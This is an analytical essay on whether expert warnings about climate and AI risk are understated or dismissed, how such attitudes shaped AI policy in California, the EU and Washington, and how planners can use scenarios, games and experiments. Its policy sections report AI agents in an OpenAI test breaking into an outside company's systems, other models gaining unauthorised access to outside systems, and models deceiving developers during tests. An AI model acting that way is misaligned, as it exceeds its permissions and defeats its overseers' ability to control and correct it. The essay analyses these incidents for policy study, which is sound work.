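Brysse and colleagues ask whether climate scientists exaggerate the dangers of climate change, and conclude that they tend to understate them. Because scientists value restraint, they demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a mild one, which the paper calls "erring on the side of least drama".

Part of their evidence comes from comparing old predictions with later measurements. In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, projected that sea level would rise less than 2 millimetres a year. Satellites measured a rise of 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. Arctic sea ice also shrank faster than the models predicted. Frozen soil in the far north holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere, but the projections left out the gases it would release as it thawed.

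The IPCC's 2007 report shows how such an underestimate can happen. The IPCC knew that parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet were changing faster than its models could explain. It had no reliable way to predict the effect, so it left any future acceleration out of its projection that sea level would rise 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100. The IPCC disclosed this in the report, but a planner who took only the numbers would have treated an unknown amount as zero. Within a few years, some scientists were estimating a rise of up to 2 metres.

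Brysse and colleagues also interviewed researchers about the pressure to sound moderate. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, said that scientists' best guesses for many climate scenarios were worse than the ones they published. His statement is direct evidence of a gap between scientists' private and public views, though it is one man's impression.

Scientists had a reason to be careful about issuing warnings. In February 1992 NASA warned that a large ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring, because its instruments had found high levels of a chemical that destroys ozone. The rest of the winter was warmer than expected and no hole appeared. The *Washington Times* accused NASA of crying wolf, and a spokesman said the agency would issue no more press releases until it had a complete story. In 2011 a hole as large as some of those over Antarctica did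 open over the Arctic. The 1992 warning was a reasonable forecast, but the criticism taught NASA to wait for more certainty than a warning can have.

The political scientist Roger Pielke (2013), in *Science is the Shortcut*, objected that there was far too little evidence of a general bias. He counted 11 predictions in the paper, of which five were accurate, five were too low and one was too high. If errors in either direction were equally likely, at least five of the six misses would be too low about 11% of the time. The evidence is weaker than this figure suggests, because two of the five low predictions concern sea level and another is the omission of frozen soil, which isn't a failed prediction in the same sense. Pielke added that the IPCC's 2007 report contained 2,744 findings, so a critic could pick out a few that exaggerated, such as a mistaken claim about Himalayan glaciers.

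Five days after Pielke published this criticism, the journal that had printed the paper asked him to leave its editorial board. The editor said Pielke seemed to have lost interest in the journal, and Pielke said he couldn't tell whether the two events were connected. If they were, he lost his seat on the board for saying that scientists were not too cautious.

Later measurements have weakened the case about sea level. In 2025 researchers at Tulane University compared the IPCC's 1996 projection with almost thirty years of satellite data. Heise's *Climate change* gives the figures as 8 centimetres projected and 9 observed. The total was close, but the projection underestimated by 2 centimetres the contribution from melting ice sheets, the most dramatic part of the story and the hardest to model. Other errors of about 1 centimetre must have partly offset this.

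The evidence fits a narrower claim than the one Brysse and colleagues make. Committees that have to agree on a number may leave out whatever they can't calculate, and the worst outcomes are often the hardest to calculate. Their forecasts can therefore be too mild even if no scientist is afraid of sounding dramatic. A panel on AI could also understate the danger if it reported only the risks it could measure.

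### What moved opinion

Good arguments and calculations seldom changed many minds on their own. Szilard's reasoning about neutrons was sound in 1933, but physicists pursued it only after the discovery of fission. The 1992 estimate of the asteroid danger led to a plan for six telescopes but little funding.

Events did more to change minds, though not always because they were good evidence. Fission gave physicists the element that Szilard's idea lacked, so they were right to change their minds. Astronomers learned very little about the danger to the earth from the comet that hit Jupiter, because they had already estimated that danger from craters and counts of asteroids. The impact mainly made the danger easier to picture. People who took the danger seriously only after the impact made the mistake that Carlsmith describes, of becoming more worried after seeing something they should already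 have expected. Bengio's change of mind after ChatGPT was more like the physicists' reaction to fission, because the program could do things that he had thought were decades away.

A respected sponsor can get an idea a hearing. Einstein's name helped Szilard reach the president, and Congress's request made the asteroid danger an official subject. Prestige can also work against an idea. When a Nobel laureate said assemblers were impossible, he gave officials an easy reason not to fund them, whether or not his chemistry was right.

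### Why such cases can't give a rate

People who warn about AI often cite Szilard. The website that tells the story of Fermi's "Nuts!" supplements a book about AI and human extinction. The story is true, but people tell it because Szilard was right. Suppose scientists make 1,000 speculative warnings and 20 of them come true. If writers remember 16 of the 20 true warnings and only 20 of the 980 false ones, then 44% of the remembered warnings will have come true, although the real rate is 2%. A sceptic who collects failed warnings will underestimate the rate instead.

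Nuclear physics also had fears that are now forgotten. In 1903 Rutherford playfully suggested that a suitable detonator might set off a wave of explosions through all matter and turn the planet into helium. In 1922 the chemist Francis Aston considered whether releasing atomic energy might detonate all the water on earth, and decided the chance was too remote to take seriously. Some of the same people correctly predicted atomic energy, and they started from the same discovery that atoms hold enormous energy, so no one could have told which ideas would come true from how they sounded.

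Even with a random sample of four warnings, two of which came true, the share of all warnings that come true could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 93%. Cases that a writer has chosen to illustrate both outcomes provide no evidence about that share, because the writer has decided the result in advance. The result also depends on when someone counts. In 1937, Szilard's chain reaction would have been on the list of ideas that came to nothing, as grey goo is now.

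For a fairer count, researchers would choose a set of journals and newspapers from, say, 1950 to 1980, and include every warning in them, before looking up how any of the warnings turned out. They would record whether each critic of a warning gave reasons or only mocked it, then compare how often the two groups were right. They would still have to decide which warnings resemble those about AI, and that choice could change the answer as much as the counting.

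## Have these attitudes changed what governments and companies prepare for?

Dismissal and vivid scenarios have both shaped what politicians say about AI, but few decisions clearly follow from either. Lobbying, rivalry with China and demonstrations of what AI can already do usually explain the decisions at least as well.

Some scholars think stories about AI strongly influence policy. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, argue that these stories narrow the range of policies people consider. They compared MIRI's warning of extinction, Marc Andreessen's manifesto in praise of technology, and a statement by DAIR, a research institute that focuses on present harms. Each text recommends policies that fit its picture of the future, but that doesn't show that the text led any official to adopt a policy. A strong case for influence would need a decision made after the idea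 appeared, an official who gave the idea as a reason for it, and no other explanation that fits as well.

### The "science fiction" objection in California

In February 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a safety bill for the largest AI models. Developers would have had to assess whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure, keep a way to shut them down, and pay for a yearly outside audit. *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by his office, lists the dangers he had in mind as cyberattacks, weapons and automated crime. These are mostly things people might do with AI, rather than a machine rebellion.

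Some technology leaders nevertheless called the basis of the bill "science fiction", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Eight California members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the concerns behind the bill were "hypothetical". The bill still passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to Bustamante, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

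Newsom had made a mild form of the objection earlier that month, when he told a technology conference that he had to distinguish demonstrable risks from hypothetical ones and couldn't solve everything. But the reasons in his veto message were ones that someone who took the danger seriously could also have given. He agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe. He objected that the bill selected models by their size and cost, although a small model in a risky setting could be more dangerous, and he asked for rules based on evidence about how AI was developing.

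Lobbying is another explanation for the veto. The San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025) reports that 165 companies and organisations registered opposition to the bill. The evidence that the "science fiction" label led to the veto is therefore moderate at best. The governor heard the objection and partly repeated it, but he might well have vetoed the bill without it.

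Ro Khanna, one of the eight members of Congress, has since become much more worried. In September 2026 he called for a ban on AI that improves itself, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI* (2026). Yet he told Mission Local that he didn't regret opposing SB 1047, because he thinks regulation should be federal. If he had opposed the bill only because the danger seemed hypothetical, he should now regret it, so he either had another reason at the time or found one later.

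After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Wiener wrote a second bill, SB 53, which included some of their recommendations and became law in September 2025. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that the largest developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and regularly send the state summaries of their risk assessments. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury.

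Legislators removed a requirement for outside audits shortly before the vote, although Newsom's own experts had recommended such audits. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The changes followed talks with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups and academics, and nobody at the state capitol has taken credit for them. Lobbying is a better explanation for the changes than dismissal of catastrophic risk, because legislators who thought the risk was fictional would have had little reason to pass the rest of the law.

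In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into an outside company's systems. A state official told a hearing in August that the incident did not meet the reporting threshold under SB 53. The law covers a loss of control if it causes death or injury. It also covers models that deceive their developers, except during tests.

Wiener says that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He said so while running for Congress, in a race that he won in November, according to The Information's *California Sends AI Safety Lawmaker to Congress*. The text of the bill does give his claim some support. The bill would have required a report within 72 hours if a model acted without a user's request in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, though a company's lawyers could have disputed whether the increase in risk was demonstrable.

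A report to the state would not have prevented the break-in, and OpenAI published an account anyway. The lack of mandatory audits probably mattered more. OpenAI let in outside investigators, but they examined only an 18-day period and agreed not to judge the company's safeguards or its response. A legally required auditor might have been able to ask what OpenAI knew and when. The veto therefore probably reduced California's ability to oversee AI companies, but people who called the danger science fiction are only partly to blame for that.

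### Loss of control in the European code

The European Union is a clearer case of a speculative account becoming part of a plan. Its AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess "systemic" risks, and a voluntary code of practice sets out how they can do so. Independent experts drafted the code in 2024 and 2025, and Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the working groups.

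The first draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI listed both loss of control and large-scale discrimination as systemic risks. In the third draft, from March 2025, companies still had to assess loss of control, but discrimination moved to a list of further risks for them to consider. Some critics objected that loss of control was too speculative for companies to be legally required to assess it. Civil-society groups objected that the drafters had demoted a documented harm. The AI Act's preamble mentions both "issues of control" and discrimination, so it didn't settle the argument.

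The final code of July 2025 names four risks that every signatory with such a model must assess: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The link between the idea and the decision is strong here because the code explicitly includes the idea.

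It is less certain how much the code changed companies' preparations. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but all three had already published policies on dangerous capabilities. Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty and measures that went beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, the one that covers loss of control. Loss of control is the most speculative risk in the code, but it doesn't seem to have been what put companies off.

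### Officials who call the danger a distraction or a hoax

In August 2025, after many users found OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointing, President Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said the "doomer narratives" had been wrong. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, said the idea of imminent AGI had been a harmful distraction and events had now disproved it. The journalist Garrison Lovely quoted both men that December in his MIT Technology Review article *The AI doomers feel undeterred*.

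These statements came too late to explain the administration's main decisions. Trump had revoked President Biden's order on AI safety in January 2025, and the White House had published its AI Action Plan in July. The plan promoted rapid development but also called for research on controlling AI systems and tests of whether the most advanced models threatened national security. In December 2025, after the advisers' remarks, Trump signed an order against state AI laws. Its stated reasons were the patchwork of fifty different sets of rules and the need to win the AI race, neither of which depends on when AGI will arrive.

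The administration became more cautious in 2026 because an existing AI model, Anthropic's Mythos, was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. Anthropic limited the model's release in April. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) describes how this alarmed officials and led to an executive order on 2 June, which asks companies to let the government test their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* attributes the shorter period to a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation. The order is strongly linked to evidence of what AI could already do, though companies don't have to take part.

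Three months later, Trump telephoned Nvidia's Jensen Huang while Huang was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles. Trump said that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax", as Scribner (2026) reported in *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call*. He suggested that the critics were helping political opponents or China. The same day, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to the Financial Express' *‘Fear plays into China’s hands’* (2026).

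Trump gave no argument about what AI systems can or can't do, so this is plain dismissal, but it is hard to link to a change in policy. He did not withdraw the June order, and in November TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington state, still described voluntary testing as his policy. A week after the call he told the United Nations that "we will only encourage superintelligence". Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* points out that he seemed not to know the term's technical meaning. He wanted government documents to say "super intelligence" because he thought "artificial" made the intelligence sound fake.

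Huang's position was more mixed. He called predictions of the end of the world "not grounded in science", but he praised the courage of Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, and said companies should pause if they feel their work is out of control. The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* reports that he also argued the panic had created a false choice between speed and safety. Nvidia's shares fell 3.4% that day because investors feared a slowdown, so Huang had an obvious interest in calming people.

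### Scenarios that reached politicians

Vice President JD Vance told New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read the "AI 2027" scenario. Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance answered that he didn't know, because China might not pause.

This shows that a detailed story can reach a very senior official, but not that it changed what he did. Vance's views on policy look much the same before and after he read it. That February, before the scenario appeared, he told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. In September 2026, when the heads of several AI companies asked for regulation, he said he felt a "bit weird" about companies begging the government to regulate them.

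Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar took the opposite view, announcing the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act early in September 2026 and unveiling it on the 23rd. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes a permanent ban on superintelligence, a pause in advanced AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules, and prison terms of up to 20 years. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* adds that courts could force companies that broke the law to dissolve.

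Sanders's office justified the bill mainly by citing recent incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had gained access to outside systems without permission. These incidents support stricter rules on testing, but a ban on superintelligence needs a further argument about systems that don't yet exist. For that argument, Sanders relied on warnings from people in the industry. The bill is therefore strongly linked to a speculative account, but it is unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

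The definition would also be hard to apply. One part covers AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains", which depends on how someone divides the domains. Another covers AI able to destroy or disempower humanity, and nobody has a test for that. The public seems less troubled by these problems. In a survey of more than 1,300 likely voters, reported by Common Dreams, 68% supported the proposal, including 63% of Republicans, and 25% opposed it. The survey came out the day after Coxon's resignation became news, and people who support a bill in a survey may not care enough about it for it to affect their vote.

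### Should governments wait for evidence?

Newsom, Huang and many researchers say that policy should follow evidence. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which Bengio led for about thirty governments, calls the difficulty of doing this the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may adopt measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, a sudden advance could leave them unprepared or make harm impossible to prevent.

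Governments have good reasons to wait before making rules. Rules cost money and are hard to remove, and people who write them for imagined systems may guess wrong. SB 53, for example, leaves deception during tests out of its reporting rules. This was sensible, since researchers often provoke bad behaviour on purpose, but the first widely known incident happened during a test. Rules can also protect large companies from smaller competitors. In TVW's summary of the debate, Yann LeCun calls centralised control of AI the biggest danger.

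In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) accept that evidence is essential but warn that demands for more of it can be used to delay action. Tobacco companies made such demands in the 1960s, and fossil-fuel companies in the 1980s. They add that the available evidence is lopsided, because companies choose what to disclose and researchers find it easier to study harms that are measurable or have happened before. A government that acts only on such evidence will neglect new dangers, much as the committee that projected sea-level rise left out the ice it couldn't model.

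The comparison with tobacco is only partly fair, because tobacco companies cast doubt on existing evidence, while nobody has comparable evidence that AI will cause extinction. The comparison applies better to incidents inside AI companies, since the companies hold most of the facts about them. Casper and colleagues conclude that the first rules should make evidence easier to obtain, and list 15 goals for such rules.

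SB 53 follows the same idea. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, says the law aims to ease the evidence dilemma by making companies disclose what they know and letting officials check it. The law has done this badly so far, because it did not require a report on the most informative incident of its first year. In August the head of the Assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether any company was complying.

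Whether a rule is worth passing now depends partly on how likely a clear warning is to come before a disaster. Suppose there is a 2% chance of an AI disaster that would cost $200 billion, and a rule costing $1 billion would halve that chance. The rule would save $2 billion on average, twice its cost, so it is worth passing now. But if nine out of ten such disasters would follow a clear warning that left time to pass the rule, acting now instead of waiting would save only a tenth of that, or $200 million. That is less than the rule costs, so waiting is better.

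That conclusion assumes that governments act on warnings. If they do so only half the time, waiting gives up 55% of the benefit (the 10% lost when no warning comes, plus half of the other 90%). That is $1.1 billion, enough to make the rule worth passing now. The case for waiting therefore depends on a government's record of responding to evidence.

### Did the July incident change plans or only talk?

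The break-in disclosed in July 2026 gave governments such a warning. ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) called it the kind of development "once seen only in science fiction". Politicians responded quickly, but mostly with proposals and requests.

| Date in 2026 | Response | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | A House bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models | Nothing unless Congress passes it |
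| August | OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 | Nothing unless the state changes the law |
| 4 September | Three state legislators ask companies to agree on a safe pace of development | Depends on the companies |
| 15 September | Ten House members from both parties ask their leaders for legislation | Depends on the leaders |
| 23 September | The Sanders–Casar bill | Nothing unless Congress passes it |

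*House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the first bill came within days of OpenAI's disclosure. But when members of Congress asked for an emergency session in September, Speaker Mike Johnson refused, saying that the country would lose the race to China and that "we don't need everyone to panic right now". The House was about to begin a recess lasting until after the elections, and Johnson started it a day early, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*.

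The incident did lead to investigations by California's attorney general and Republican senator Josh Hawley. These can uncover facts that a company would prefer to keep private. Illinois also passed a law in 2026 that requires outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). However, states were already writing AI safety laws before the incident, so it may not have prompted this one.

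OpenAI changed its position on regulation, at least in public. Its leaders had opposed SB 1047. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that in August the company asked the state to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for attempts to get past another organisation's security. This would be a real improvement, but it is designed for the kind of incident that had just happened. OpenAI also kept releasing models. KALW's *Lawmakers demand more safeguards on OpenAI, following cyber attack* (2026) reports that the company published its investigation on 26 August, days before it launched its next model.

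The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development in September, after the "Pacing the Frontier" statement and Coxon's resignation. Their statements are weak evidence that they have changed their plans. A company that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals, so its leaders could sincerely want a general slowdown without slowing their own development.

So far, the incident has affected who asks for rules far more than the rules themselves, though a few months is a short time to pass a law and it may still lead to one. Officials did act on Mythos within two months, but that order was voluntary and concerned cyberattacks, a danger that security agencies already knew how to think about.

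### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Krishnan called talk of imminent AGI a distraction because he wanted less regulation, but many critics who want more regulation use the same word. *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a June 2023 editorial in *Nature*, argues in a passage reproduced by the AI Now Institute that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race for it, which helps technology companies attract investment and resist rules. It adds that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Amba Kak, the institute's director, made the charge of boundary-work against the people who raise the alarm, telling *Nature* that industry leaders' letters were "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert".

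*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay in *Noema* by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, makes the fullest case that attention is limited. Governments pass only so many laws a year, researchers can study only so many problems, and money spent on one danger can't be spent on another. Richards and colleagues think extinction by a rogue AI is possible but very unlikely, since AI depends on people for power, chips and repairs. They also expect clear warning signs, such as a fully automated supply chain, before the danger becomes serious. They object to making existential risk from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but they don't want research on it to stop.

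They also argue that rules against the two kinds of danger can conflict. A limit on releasing AI models openly might keep a dangerous system out of circulation, but it could also make AI less transparent and strengthen monopolies. This argument is better than the general one about attention because it identifies a specific harm. It doesn't apply to measures such as audits and incident reports, which can help with both kinds of danger.

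Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether talk of extinction distracts the public. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read randomly assigned news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms, or its benefits, and then rated how worried they were about various dangers.

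Participants worried much more about immediate harms, such as misinformation and discrimination, than about extinction. Reading headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms. Because the samples were large and Hoes and Gilardi had registered their plans in advance, this is good evidence against the claim that hearing about one danger distracts people from the other. But participants read only a few headlines and answered soon afterwards, so the experiments can't show what years of such coverage would do.

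The experiments also tested how worried people were, and a person can be very worried about two dangers at once. Richards and colleagues were mainly concerned about laws, funding and researchers' time, which the experiments didn't measure. These are more limited, since a committee can't spend the same afternoon on two bills.

California provides limited evidence that debate over catastrophic AI risk did not severely distract legislators from present harms. SB 1047, a bill about catastrophic risk, took up much of their attention and failed. In the same season, Newsom signed 17 other AI bills, including measures on deepfakes, children and workers, according to Linklaters' *A delicate balance*. The state might have passed more laws on present harms without SB 1047, but a severe distraction would probably have left fewer than 17.

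By contrast, when the European code's drafters chose which risks every signatory must assess, they kept loss of control, a speculative danger, and dropped discrimination, a documented harm. People still have some protection from discrimination because the AI Act has separate rules on it in areas such as hiring and credit.

Nobody seems to have measured the effect on research funding, which probably depends on who is paying. A donor who gives to AI safety out of fear of extinction might otherwise have given to pandemic prevention, or to nothing, so the donation may take very little money away from research on biased algorithms. But a public research council with a fixed AI budget has to take the money from other AI research.

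## How can planners use speculative futures without being misled?

A detailed account of the future can help planners work out what they would need if it came true, but it gives them no good way to judge how likely it is. This applies to scenarios, games, commissioned fiction and experiments. Planners can learn a lot from them if they get their probabilities from somewhere else.

### Scenario planning

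*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) traces scenario planning to strategists of the 1960s such as Herman Kahn of RAND, an American research organisation. Kahn described nuclear wars in detail so that officials would think about what to do during and after one.

The oil company Shell made the method famous. In the early 1970s its managers expected oil to stay cheap and plentiful. A planning group led by Pierre Wack worked out what that would require. Among other things, the producing countries would have to keep pumping as much as consumers wanted, even when they had no use for the extra money. The group then described futures in which the price rose sharply and asked managers how they would respond. Arab producers cut supplies in October 1973, and Shell came through the crisis much better than its rivals.

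The Shell example covers one company in one crisis, and people remember it because the method seemed to work. Nobody can know how Shell would have done without the scenarios. But Wack's question is useful whatever happens, because it exposes the assumptions behind an existing plan.

Planners now often start from a decision, such as whether to build a new laboratory. They list the forces that could affect it, set aside those that are nearly certain, and pick two that are important and uncertain. Combining two possible outcomes for each force gives four futures. The planners write a story about each future, check how the plan would do in all four, and note early signs that would suggest each future was coming.

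RAND has published eight scenarios for a world with AGI. In "Cold War 2", development spreads widely and strengthens America's rivals. In "The Corked Bottle", governments halt development after a large malfunction. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* includes "Plateau", in which AI never becomes general. In that scenario, American investment stalls in the mid-2020s. This has already proved wrong, but planners still need a scenario in which progress slows later.

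Reading several scenarios protects planners from fixing on one story, but it can also inflate their probabilities, as it did for Tetlock's experts. So planners should write down their probabilities before reading the scenarios and, if they revise them afterwards, check that they still add up to 100%.

### Tabletop exercises

A tabletop exercise adds other people, who may not do what the planner expects. In Intelligence Rising, the game that Gruetzemacher and colleagues study, four teams play two governments and two technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policies, such as a treaty or a spying operation, and divides up its AI research without knowing the other teams' choices. A facilitator then works out the results, sometimes by rolling a die.

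Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew on 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. Theft of AI models or research secrets was one of the most common events in the games. Companies often assured governments that they cared about safety while neglecting it internally, and governments were usually slow to react. In about a third of the most recent games, the players acting as China seized Taiwan's chip factories, mainly to get computing power.

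These results don't show how often such events would happen in reality. The three facilitators helped design the game, decided what each action led to, and wrote the paper. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. Most of the players came from Europe and North America, so China was usually played by Westerners guessing what Chinese officials would do. The thefts in the games are still a good reason to check how well companies protect their models.

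The designers made AI progress in the game faster than they expected it to be in reality, to challenge players' assumptions, and later found that the faster pace was closer to what happened. They also assumed that large companies would lead, so they did not foresee the rise of smaller ones such as OpenAI.

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises are shorter, at two hours, and need no preparation. In each, 10 to 16 people play senior officials who must advise the president. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one scenario. It begins with a cyberattack of unknown origin that takes over vehicles, drones and robots and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the story, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading around the world.

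If China was behind the attack, the players wanted to prepare for a wider war, but if a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help to contain it. They therefore wanted a faster way to identify the attacker. They also looked for steps that would make sense in either case, such as strengthening the defences of power and water systems and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

A planner who thinks a robot insurgency very unlikely can still use that list, because ordinary hackers also attack power systems. RAND's Girven says the aim is "not prediction but preparedness". But the choice of scenario affects the list. People who spend two hours on rogue AI will ask for defences against it, and nobody in the room has to compare the cost with that of preparing for, say, a flood.

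### Do the exercises improve decisions?

There are now many such exercises. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* mentions hundreds of simulations, and *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises about a virus designed with AI, which involved 119 people. Much less is known about whether participants make better decisions afterwards.

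Smith and colleagues recorded which questions the players struggled with, and which capabilities and plans they wished they had. This helps identify gaps, but it can't show whether the players became better at handling a crisis. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report, as facilitators' impressions, that players' beliefs changed greatly and that the game made it easier to discuss ideas that would sound too speculative at work. CSER, the Cambridge research centre that helped to develop the game, says on its *Intelligence Rising* page that organisers survey players before and after, with results to follow.

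Even a large change in belief wouldn't show that the game had helped, because imagining an event can make it seem more likely. Students in Carroll's study became more confident that a candidate would win after imagining it. Someone who has spent an afternoon acting out an AI race may come to expect one for the same reason.

A better test would randomly assign some officials to an exercise and others to a written briefing with the same facts. Six months later, both groups would plan a response to a new simulated crisis, and judges who didn't know which officials had done the exercise would score the plans. Some of the simulated crises should be false alarms, because an exercise that taught officials to suspect rogue AI in every crisis could make their decisions worse.

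### Commissioned fiction

From 2020 to 2023, the French defence ministry paid for a "Red Team" of about ten writers and illustrators, who imagined threats to France between 2030 and 2060. Military staff and academics worked with them to keep the stories plausible. One story describes a nation of pirates, many of them driven from home by rising seas. In another, people live inside personalised versions of reality, so an army trying to evacuate a city can't get everyone to see the same danger.

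Novelists can help because they are used to working out how people would react, and they don't have to defend a ministry's existing plans. But the ministry kept some of the stories secret, so it is hard for outsiders to judge whether the stories changed any decisions. The published ones would be easy to misuse, because in thirty years someone could pick the story that came closest to the truth and call it a prediction.

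RAND's April 2026 review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, credits science fiction with predictive value because writers explored cyberspace and ubiquitous social media before they existed. Because these successes are hand-picked, they show only that writers sometimes think of possibilities that trend lines would miss, but that is a good enough reason for planners to commission a story.

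### Experiments on technologies that don't exist yet

Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025), in *The Science Fiction Science Method*, propose testing how people behave with a future technology before it exists. Researchers simulate the technology, randomly assign people to different versions of it, for example with different rules, and measure what they do. The simplest simulation is a written description. More realistic ones use mock apps, virtual reality, or a robot that a hidden person controls.

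The three had already done this with driverless cars. In studies from 2016 onwards, they asked people whom a car should protect in an unavoidable crash. As citizens, people wanted cars to save as many lives as possible, but as buyers they preferred cars that protected their passengers. A government that asked people only what they wanted as citizens might have passed a popular rule and then found that few people wanted to buy the cars. In other experiments, people cooperated less with helpful machines than with helpful humans, because they thought it acceptable to exploit a machine.

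Rahwan and colleagues identify three ways such experiments can fail. People may be bad at imagining how they would behave, the real technology may turn out differently, and society may change before it arrives. About twenty years ago, for example, researchers asked the public about using nanotechnology to improve people's minds, but nanotechnology did not develop in that direction.

For these reasons, they think the method is poorly suited to technologies that are far off, take years to show their effects, or would change almost everything at once. They suggest waiting until at least a small prototype exists. Most of these problems apply to superintelligence, so they advise researchers to study narrower uses of AI instead. They also warn that exact numbers from such experiments can look more certain than they are.

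A narrower experiment could still help people who plan for automated AI research. Researchers could ask engineers to supervise an AI agent, secretly played by a person, that does excellent work but sometimes exceeds its permissions. They could then measure how many engineers stop it, and whether fewer do so when a deadline is close. The result would show how far a company can rely on human supervisors if real agents misbehave, though not whether those agents will misbehave.

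### Where the probabilities can come from

None of these methods produces a probability, so planners also need forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* compares the main sources of forecasts. Language models wrote most of the paper under the direction of RAND's researchers, who checked and revised it. The table summarises the paper's judgments.

| Method | Main strength | Main gap |
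|---|---|---|
| Surveys of experts | Draw on people who know the technology | Experts have no track record on AGI, and wording changes their answers |
| Prediction markets and forecasting sites | React quickly and do well on clear, short-run questions | They need a narrow definition of AGI, which probably makes the dates too early |
| Models based on computing power | Make every assumption visible | Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude, and few outsiders have tested the models |
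| Extending current trends | Uses things that people can measure | Misses sudden breakthroughs and plateaus |
| Companies' investment | People are risking real money | The companies that spend most also make the boldest predictions |
| Scenarios and fiction | Help people imagine breaks in a trend | The review discusses them in only one paragraph |

The review also explains why officials often ignore forecasts. Knowing that an event has a 20% chance doesn't help an official who needs to know whether a policy would change that chance. A more useful forecast gives the probability of the event both with and without the policy.

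*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), a RAND review of scenario exercises, reports that players' advice varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. Planners can avoid much of this confusion by replacing "AGI" with specific events.

### Turning a story into checkable claims

"AI automates AI research" is too vague to score or plan around, so the table breaks it into three claims. The probabilities are rough judgments for illustration.

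| Claim | Probability | Early sign | Action when the sign appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027, an AI system working alone completes at least half of 20 unpublished AI research projects that would each take a skilled person a month | 60% | A system completes half of a similar set of one-week projects | Government testers get access to new models before companies use them for their own research |
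| By the end of 2028, an outside evaluator estimates that AI has at least tripled the pace of progress at a leading company | 45% | Two estimates in a row are above 2 | The company sends the government monthly reports and tightens its protection against theft |
| By the end of 2029, a leading company trains a model that beats its previous best without people choosing any of the experiments | 30% | AI runs a small training project this way from start to finish | The company and the government agree who can stop a training run, and rehearse it |

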